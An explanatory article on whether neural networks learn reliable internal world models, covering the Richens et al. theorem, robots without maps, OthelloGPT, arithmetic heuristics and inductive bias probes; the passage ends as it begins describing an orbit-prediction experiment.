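# Reliability of the internal models that AI systems learn, compared with explicitly designed models

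## What an internal model is, and what it means to rely on one

A world model, or internal model, is something inside a system that tracks the state of its environment and predicts how that state changes. An ordinary chess program has one that people wrote and can read. It stores which piece is on each square and computes the board that would follow from any move. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the output fits a body of examples. In the process, the network may come to hold a world model that nobody designed. Engineers who build a system for a car or a power grid can either supply a model themselves or train a network and rely on whatever forms inside it. Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on either.

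Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, lists several definitions and says that none is generally agreed on. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term covers learned simulators, video generators and sometimes even plain rules for choosing actions. The mathematics of sequential decisions provides a more precise definition.

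### State and change

The *state* of an environment is the set of facts about it that suffice to predict what can happen next. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires a state to include everything about the past that still affects the future. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces is not enough, because the game can end in a draw if a position keeps recurring. A proper chess program also keeps the history of positions, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*.

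A representation can leave out facts that don't affect the future. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of predicting whether a drawer will open, where the representation can omit the texture of the wood but has to keep track of the latch. The latch is often out of sight, so Zhu distinguishes the state from the *observation*, the part of the state that reaches the system's sensors. The system has to infer the rest from what it saw and did earlier.

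The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and an action a. The textbook chapter illustrates it with a robot that collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans on a high battery, the charge stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it waits, the charge stays the same. A short table of these probabilities describes everything that can happen to the battery.

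Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any estimate P̂ of this function whose error has a limit:

| P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) | ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest error allowed. A system can forecast any longer course of events by chaining one-step predictions of this kind, but the errors can compound. Suppose α is really 0.90 and the robot's model has 0.85. The model is off by 0.05 for one search, but for three searches in a row without a drop in charge, it gives a probability of 0.61 when the true probability is 0.73.

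Some researchers use a less demanding definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count a network as containing a world model if a simple function can turn its internal activity into a meaningful description of the current state of the world, even if the network cannot simulate the results of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds the same division across the literature between understanding the present state and predicting future ones.

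Mitchell describes a useful scale of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, illustrated with the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the planets shows which is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where Mercury will be. A simulator that includes gravity can also show how the Earth would orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. On this scale, a representation of the state is only a map, and a world model in the full sense is at least an orrery. Finding a map inside a network is a real discovery, but it doesn't show whether the network can work out what happens next.

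### Written, separate and implicit

An *explicit model* is a world model that forms a separate, designed part of the system. It may be a *written model*, whose rules or equations people can read. Satellite navigation is a familiar example. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to record every street and intersection and then run a search over the resulting map. Anyone can open such a map and compare it with the streets, but it can still be wrong. If a road closes and the map still shows it as open, the mismatch is a *model error*, and the search will still send drivers down that road.

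An explicit model can also be a *separate learned model*. Engineers give it a fixed place in the design, but its content comes from data. *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a two-part program that learns to play a video game. A large network first learned how the game unfolds, and a much smaller controller then learned to play with the help of that network. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that this design is attractive because the system can rehearse inside its model when real-world trials would be slow, costly or unsafe. Engineers can run the model on its own and compare its forecasts with the real game, but if they look inside it they find only numbers and no rules.

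An *implicit model* is a world model that training may produce inside a network with no part set aside for it. Chatbots are the most familiar possible example, though whether they contain world models at all is disputed. The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a network that first learns to predict the next piece of text. Marcus observes that nobody can point to the place in it that stores the facts about a given person.

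The use of "explicit" also varies. Oh reserves it for models of change that a system learns separately, which would exclude the navigation map. The wider sense follows Li and colleagues, who classify a model by whether the system's designers determined where it is. Some recent designs are hard to classify this way. The "world-action models" that Zhu describes use shared components to predict future observations and choose actions, so the predicting part has no clear boundary.

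Researchers can look for an implicit model with probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from the network's internal activity. If a very simple probe succeeds, the fact is present in that activity, though the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues recount a case in which a single unit in a network tracked the sentiment of product reviews. Fixing that unit at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text.

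### Three questions about reliability

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an engineering definition of reliability: the ability to do a job without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Whether a world model meets this definition depends on the answers to three questions.

Tests on a representative sample can show fairly well whether a model is accurate on familiar inputs. These are inputs like the training data for a learned model, or the conditions the designers had in mind for an explicitly designed one.

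One test of an internal model is whether it stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs, which specialists call "out of distribution". NIST treats this as a matter of robustness and includes uses that nobody anticipated. The strictest standard is *soundness*, which means that the model never produces an output that the true rules forbid, whatever valid input came before.

Can anyone check the model beforehand? Whoever decides whether to put the system to work needs grounds for expecting good answers to the other two questions. More testing helps only up to a point. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles if conditions stay the same. It adds that conditions may change, since human drivers could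 become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The conclusion is a little generous even for unchanged conditions, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation's much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to log those hours. Confidence at that level has to rest partly on reasoning about the design, so it matters a great deal whether people can read the model.

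A model that does well on one question may do badly on the next. The navigation map, for example, is accurate and open to inspection, but it fails on the day of the road closure. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar gap in the behaviour of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They scored 15 models, released over two years, on whether each behaved the same way on repeated runs, coped with small disturbances, gave warning of its own failures and limited the damage. The models had become much more capable, but their reliability had improved only slightly. These scores measure behaviour and do not directly reveal any internal model, but they show that rising average performance can hide unreliability.

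### A walker on five cells

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a world small enough to check by hand. A walker starts in cell 1 of a line of five cells. At each step it may go left, stay or go right, but it cannot leave the line. The state is the number of the cell, and the written model is a counter with limits:

- The counter starts at 1.
- "Right" adds 1, and is legal only when the counter is below 5.
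- "Left" subtracts 1, and is legal only when the counter is above 1.
- "Stay" changes nothing and is always legal.

After right, right, left, right, right, the counter is at 4, so the walker can legally take one more step to the right but not two. Each move changes the counter exactly as it changes the walker's position, and no legal move can take the counter below 1 or above 5. The model is therefore correct for walks of any length, and there is no need to test it on thousands of them.

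The researchers then trained five kinds of neural network to predict each next move in walks of 100 steps, without supplying a counter. A common way to score such a network is to check whether its top guess is a legal move. All five kinds scored 100%.

A predictor that ignores the walk and always answers "stay" also never names an illegal move, because staying is legal in every cell, yet it holds no information about where the walker is. Counting how often the guess matches the walker's actual move doesn't distinguish this predictor from one with the perfect counter either. Each move in this experiment is chosen at random from the legal ones, with equal probability, so any legal guess is right a third of the time in the three middle cells and half the time in the two end cells. Over a long walk, "stay" is right 5 times in 13, or about 38%, and a predictor with the perfect counter can do no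 better.

A stricter test checks every move the predictor treats as possible. The constant answer fails this test because it rules out left and right everywhere. But cells 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same three moves, so they look identical one step ahead. Telling cells 3 and 4 apart takes two steps, because moving right twice is legal from cell 3 but takes the walker off the line from cell 4.

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues gives the general rule that, for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, and that sequence may be long. Their extreme example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A predictor that gives every column the same probability, whatever has happened so far, offers a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are so rarely full. Vafa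 and colleagues also prove that a predictor which gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every valid sequence has recovered the rules in full. Next-step success short of that standard is weak evidence of a model.

Another test showed that the networks trained on the five cells did differ from the "stay" rule. The researchers gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained the networks on a few labelled walks. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to two walks ending in the same cell, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM, an older design, scored highest at 0.78. The transformer, the design behind most chatbots, scored 0.48. Without the earlier training on walks, the two scored 0.46 and 0.27. The networks had evidently learned something about position from that training, but none of them behaved like the counter.

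Researchers take four positions on results like these. Richens and colleagues hold that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to settings with chance and hidden facts. Marcus, as well as Vafa and colleagues, see networks that succeed without a coherent model, often through special rules that fit the task at hand and fail elsewhere. One such network forecast planetary orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravitation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous uses call for a mathematical model of the world that people can audit, so that a proof of safety has something to refer to. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, and Colas, Mills and colleagues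 (2025), in *Language and Experience*, propose combining neural networks that interpret language with structured models that do the reasoning.

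## The case that capable agents must contain a model of their world

The idea that success at a task requires a model is older than machine learning. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a paper in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that making a model is necessary, though engineers had treated it as optional. By a regulator they meant anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as an airport control tower coping with snow and mechanical emergencies. They judged its success by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of scatter that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

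Conant and Ashby's proof starts from a regulator that is as successful as possible. Suppose it sometimes acts one way and sometimes another in the same situation, with different outcomes. Favouring one of those actions would make the outcomes less scattered, so the regulator could not have been as successful as possible. All the actions it might take in a given situation must lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one of them and be equally successful. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each situation. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions mirror the system's events through that rule.

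This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. As Richens and colleagues point out, the rule may assign the same action to every situation. A valve that keeps a tank at one level in all weather by staying shut is a perfect regulator by this standard, yet it holds no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby also concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since an airport that had the same accident every day would score perfectly.

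Control theory has a related but more exact result, the internal model principle. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues set out its assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). An environment produces disturbances that affect a machine, called the plant, and a controller acts on the plant to counter them. Suppose the controller always eventually brings the plant to its target and holds it there, whatever the starting conditions. Under some further assumptions, the controller must contain a model of whatever causes the disturbances. For example, to cancel a steady vibration completely, it must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency.

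That is a real model, with states that change in step with the thing it represents, but it covers only how disturbances unfold by themselves. It leaves out the effects of actions because the environment in this theory takes no input from the controller. The theory also requires the controller to observe the plant completely, and Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to justify.

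### Robots without maps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. Two robots from his laboratory, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was near. Their control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The cars wandered about, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects. One layer of the program drew a car towards anything that moved, and a lower layer stopped it before it hit its target, both without using a map or a forecast.

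Research on artificial life has produced many similar cases. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles them with Conant and Ashby by changing what counts as a model. They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates from its sensors. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's description. A toy car may have a model in this sense, but that doesn't give us a reason to rely on the model for predictions.

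Tom and Jerry only had to respond to what was near them at the time. Richens and colleagues ask what changes when an agent has to complete long sequences of steps for a wide range of goals.

### The setting of the 2025 theorem

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. In the main theorem, the policy is deterministic. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

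The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Such goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and a larger goal can be to complete any one of several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

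The agent's *failure rate*, δ, means that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Theorem 1 holds that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

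| P̂ − P | ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The error shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or can handle deeper goals.

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. For example, when the can-collecting robot searches on a high battery, the charge stays high with probability α, and an outsider wants to find α from the robot's choices alone.

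The outsider sets a goal that involves 25 searches on a high battery, with recharging in between whenever the charge has dropped. The robot meets the goal if it starts by searching and the charge then stays high at most k times out of 25, or if it starts by waiting and the charge then stays high more than k times. It can't influence how often the charge stays high, so it can only pick the likelier option, and its first action shows which one it picked.

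Suppose α is 0.90. When k is 22, the first option has a 46% chance of success and the second 54%, so a perfect robot begins by waiting. When k is 23, the first option has a 73% chance, so the robot begins by searching. The outsider tries each value of k, sees the switch at 23, subtracts one half and divides by 25 to get 0.90, the true value. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because it must reach at least 90% of the better option's chance, and at 22 the worse option offers only 86%.

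Each of the 25 attempts uses two sub-goals, one for searching on a high battery and one for the outcome. The opening action adds one more, for a total depth of 51. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the outsider recovers the whole transition function without looking inside the robot.

### Common and rare events

At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that a transition with a true probability of 0.5 comes out right to within about 0.105. A transition with a probability of 0.01 comes out right to within about 0.021, which is twice its own size. The same formula gives these limits for deeper goals:

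| True probability | Largest error, depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The errors for rare events are small in absolute terms but large relative to the events' probabilities. This is because, in an either-or goal with 25 attempts, any event with a probability below about 2.7% is more likely than not to never occur. Even a perfect agent therefore makes the same choices whether the event's probability is 1%, 0.1% or zero. The bound falls to zero for impossible transitions, but an estimate of zero could equally mean that the event is rare.

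Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent to check its behaviour in domains they cannot yet model themselves. In dangerous uses, the events of most interest would often be rare. If an event had a one-in-a-billion chance and the agent's failure rate were 0.1, the agent would have to handle goals more than two billion steps deep before the guaranteed limit on the model's error was as small as the probability itself.

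Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 451 has the same error limit as one that achieves nine tenths of it up to depth 51. Poor performance on long tasks can therefore be stronger evidence of a model than good performance on short ones.

At the other extreme, some agents have only goals that they must reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind puts no limit on any transition probability. Their proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot rule any of them out. In a more ordinary world, such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. The result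 is therefore compatible with robots like Tom and Jerry, which got by on immediate reactions.

### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the best-trained agents' average error to 0.031, probably because their estimates of the world were slightly off.

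At every level of training, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem provides no guarantee at that rate. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since a real agent is more likely to have a good average than a good worst case.

But these agents were designed with explicit models. Each one estimated the transition function from its training data and then planned with that estimate. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can recover an existing model, but not whether a network without a designed model would develop one.

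### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that see everything and never act at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes removes both restrictions. If an agent may act at random, the new result requires its failure rate to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose between the two options by coin toss and achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error limit is also looser. With 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for a probability of 0.5, and from 0.021 to about 0.087 for a probability of 0.01.

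When extended to hidden states, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill at navigation. The agent only has to choose its first action correctly. After that, it can do no better than move at random until it happens to reach the right state, and it has no deadline. If delays carried a penalty, the theorem might no longer hold.

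The goals also refer to the true states of the world, which the agent may never observe, so it can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could perform perfectly without any information about the transition probabilities. A robot's instructions and rewards usually depend on what someone can observe, so goals about observations may be closer to practice. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world could be recovered with such goals.

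The original proof uses goals that join a huge number of possible sequences. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as having the charge stay high five times in a row or drop twice in a row. For agents that do not act at random, the error shrinks faster with depth than in the original general bound.

### Whether the agent uses the model

All these results concern information that an outsider can recover from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Two tables would be enough to build an agent that clearly does not. Their 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. For each one, the first table would list the right first action for 25 values of k, which makes 50,000 entries. The second table, with 400 entries, would give the action that leads from each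 state towards each other state. An agent that only looked up these entries would make every choice that the proof requires at depth 51. An outsider could extract a good model from this agent, although it never predicts anything and would count as a look-up table on Andreas's scale.

A defender of the theorem can reply that such a table covers only the goals used in the proof. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold the answers to all of them. An agent that could handle any of these goals would need a compact way to work out what to do, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes memory limits that the theorem does not. Direct evidence has to come from inside the network, such as the signs of planning researchers found in an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

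### Whether real agents are competent enough

The theorem also depends on competence at goals that few people would think to train or test, such as a robot searching 25 times and keeping its battery high on at most 22 of those searches. These goals amount to questions about probability, so a sceptic could say that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, because an agent that always bets correctly on how often something will happen must have information about how often it happens. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough. They also argue that starting from competence, which people can measure, is better than assuming that an agent has a world model.

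Measuring the failure rate to the theorem's standard would be hard, however, because the rate has to hold for every goal in the set. One complete failure removes the guarantee, as happened in the paper's own small world. Real environments also break the theorem's other assumptions, because they change over time and usually have too many states to list.

The assumption that the world never changes matters most for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two quantities in an environment always vary together because one causes the other. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could reach every goal in that environment without any information about which is the cause. The agent might then fail if something changed only one of them. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved a stronger conclusion about agents with a stronger kind of competence. If an agent can adapt to a wide enough range of such changes, it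 must have learned a causal model.

The theorem is therefore best suited to a very general agent in a stable world. Many networks have narrower tasks, such as forecasting orbits, giving directions or playing a single game, and can do them extremely well without meeting the theorem's conditions. Training could still have given those networks a patchwork of special rules rather than a single model.

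## The case that networks learn many special rules instead of one model

Researchers saw networks learn patchworks of special rules long before chatbots. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well, but partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. Another network learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. Both networks had learned *heuristics*, rules of thumb that fit most of the training examples but aren't based on how lesions or paddles work.

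Marcus, Mitchell, and Vafa and colleagues suspect that much larger networks often do the same thing with many more rules. A network with thousands of heuristics could be right on nearly every familiar input and still contain nothing like the counter that tracks the walker on five cells. Its accuracy on familiar inputs would be poor evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones, because each rule covers only a small range of cases.

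### Chess without a board

Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable record of particular things that the system can update, such as the positions of the pieces in a game. This is stricter than defining it as a transition function, which predicts the next state. Even an ant has a world model by Marcus's standard, because it keeps estimating its position as it wanders and can head straight home. Marcus doubts that a transition function would be enough for general intelligence, and an agent could satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues without having a world model in his sense.

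Marcus's main example is chess. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, and books and websites cover the common openings in detail, so a language model can play these moves by imitation. By the middle of the game there are billions of possibilities, and Marcus reports that language models then play worse and begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that illegal move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to make an illegal move after four moves. Marcus concludes that these models never form a record of the board.

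An illegal move proves that a network's model of the board is unsound, but not that the network has no model. A network with an imprecise or partial record of the board would also make illegal moves, mainly in unusual positions. There is also evidence that some chess networks do more than imitate. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, represents the best future moves internally and that in some positions its choice depends on them. However, Leela receives the current board as input, whereas a chatbot has to work out the position from a list of moves.

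### Local rules in an Othello network

Marcus calls work on the board game Othello the only solid result he has seen in favour of a full internal model. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT, a transformer, learned to predict legal moves from 20 million games given only as lists of moves. Simple probes can recover the board position from its internal activity, which impressed Mitchell, who had been sceptical.

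*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which a group of student researchers looked at how OthelloGPT works out the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit pushes the network's record towards giving B4, C4 and D4 to that player. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs beside it in the row. But the move could instead have trapped discs in the column or along a diagonal, leaving the row unchanged. Other units apply other rules, some of which conflict, but their combined effect is almost always correct. The students conjectured that OthelloGPT adds up many rules like this instead of running a short general procedure.

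Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. Such a system can be accurate, but it is hard to adapt. Changing the board size might take one line in an ordinary Othello program, but Mitchell points out that OthelloGPT's rules could not easily carry over to a 10-by-10 board.

The network's design may explain some of this. OthelloGPT has eight layers, each working on the output of the one before, but a game can last 60 moves. It therefore has too few steps to update the board one move at a time, as a person would, and must process many moves at once. Rules that are usually right may be a practical way to do that. A network with a different design might learn something closer to a single model from the same games.

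Other researchers drew a more favourable conclusion from similar evidence. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a method that summarises each unit's behaviour as a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions. Many units followed compact rules that matched the game, and changing these units altered the network's behaviour predictably. The researchers took this as support for the view that the network reasons in a rule-like way from an internal model of the board, although some of its computation was more spread out across units.

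The disagreement is partly about words, since an ordinary Othello program is also a set of rules. But a programmer can verify that the program's rules cover every square and every position, while nobody has shown that OthelloGPT's rules do.

### Arithmetic with overlapping rules

Arithmetic is a good test because a short, fully general procedure exists and children learn it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such a procedure in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They used two-number problems, such as 226 − 68, with numbers and answers of at most 1,000. They identified the parts of the network that produce the answer by swapping activity between problems. About 200 units in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the performance.

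One of these units becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. If a second unit does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers between 140 and 165, then only 158, the correct answer, is made more likely by all three. No single unit has to do the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to simple patterns of this kind.

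They then tested whether the model depends on these patterns. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The remaining patterns still supported the right answer. Next, for each problem, they switched off units from several of the patterns that applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The model relied on these patterns at each of those stages, rather than switching to or from a general method.

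On average, more patterns applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker. Adding more rules of the same kind would therefore not necessarily make the model reliable.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found something closer to an algorithm. They report that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on circles. Adding on a circle is like moving around a clock face. On a dial with ten marks, starting at 8 and moving forward 6 marks leads to 4, the last digit of 14. In the model GPT-J, some layers combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

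GPT-J was one of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so the two accounts describe the same network. Both could be partly right, because units that favour a range of answers might get their information from the helix. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence for both views and tries to connect them through a layer-by-layer account of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also plays a part in other operations, but they propose the clock-like method only for addition, whereas the evidence for heuristics covers all four basic operations. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they chose the categories of patterns themselves and that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that received each digit separately might learn something more like the method taught in schools.

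### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network's internal organisation matters even when it gives the right answers. Their example is two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program produced variations on them. Symmetrical shapes appeared first, then something like a face, and finally a skull, which nobody had set out to make. The researchers trained the second network by the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's numbers to reduce its error, until its picture was effectively identical to the first network's.

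In the first network, the two halves of the skull come largely from the same components. Changing a single number can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the second network, the symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and changing a number distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job in different places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

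No test of the picture could reveal this difference, because both networks give the right colour at every point. It shows up only when someone changes the network, for example by training it on something new. The difference would not affect the reliability of a system that never changes and that people have tested on every possible input, but few real systems are like that.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same weakness. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. It apparently used different methods for the two sums. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues can't tell why. It may have merged the methods into one, or learned enough separate methods to hide the gaps. Their evidence about internal structure comes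 mostly from networks that each draw a single image, and they accept that training on far more data might produce a unified representation.

### The inductive bias probe

Studies of a network's internal parts can lead to competing descriptions, so Vafa and colleagues designed a test of behaviour. A few examples always fit many different rules, and any learner has to prefer some of these rules to others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. A physicist with a few measurements of a new planet would extrapolate from them in a way that agrees with Newton's laws. A network that has learned a world model should likewise extrapolate from new examples in a way that agrees with that model.

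Their *inductive bias probe* extends the labelling test from the five cells. Unlike the probes discussed elsewhere, it does not read facts from internal activity. For Othello, the researchers randomly assign each board a label, 0 or 1, and give that label to every list of moves that leads to the board. They retrain the network on 100 labelled lists and record which labels it predicts for others. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and compare the predictions for pairs of lists.

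The comparison produces two measures. Let m(x) be the label that the retrained network gives to a list of moves x. Then

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same board )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | different boards )

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither measure means much alone. A network that gave every list the same label would respect state perfectly but never distinguish one state from another. A network that answered at random would not respect state at all, but it would distinguish states very well, because two different boards should get different labels only half the time.

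The earlier scores for the five cells were for respecting state. The LSTM scored 0.92 for distinguishing state, and the transformer scored 0.68. The results for Othello were worse overall, even though the networks had trained on 20 million games and their top guesses were almost always legal moves. The other designs in the table are the RNN, an older relative of the LSTM, and Mamba and Mamba-2, two recent alternatives to the transformer.

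| Network | Top guess legal | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A transformer never trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures, so learning to predict moves gave the trained transformer no advantage on this test.

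Another experiment in the same paper had a more favourable result. The researchers retrained the networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer previously trained on games got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training, so the earlier training had clearly provided useful information about the board. The probe also used only the first ten moves of the game, so it may not represent play in general. Still, networks that scored better on the probe tended to do better on practical tasks like this one.

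### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Vafa and colleagues also asked what the networks had learned in place of the full board. Many different Othello boards allow exactly the same next moves, as the three middle cells of the walker's line do, so distinguishing between them does not improve a network's prediction of the next move.

The researchers retrained networks to reconstruct the board. The Mamba networks often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. In the probe, all five network designs were also worse at distinguishing different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. The transformer, for example, scored 0.46 on these pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves.

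This explains how a network can be very good at its original task but unreliable at a closely related one. The discs it gets wrong may not affect which moves are legal next but may determine who is winning. Vafa and other colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch in a network that gave near-perfect driving directions in New York without an accurate map of the city (MIT, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, 2024).

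### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict planets' orbits would also learn Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had made such predictions in the seventeenth century by describing the orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also applied to many other problems.

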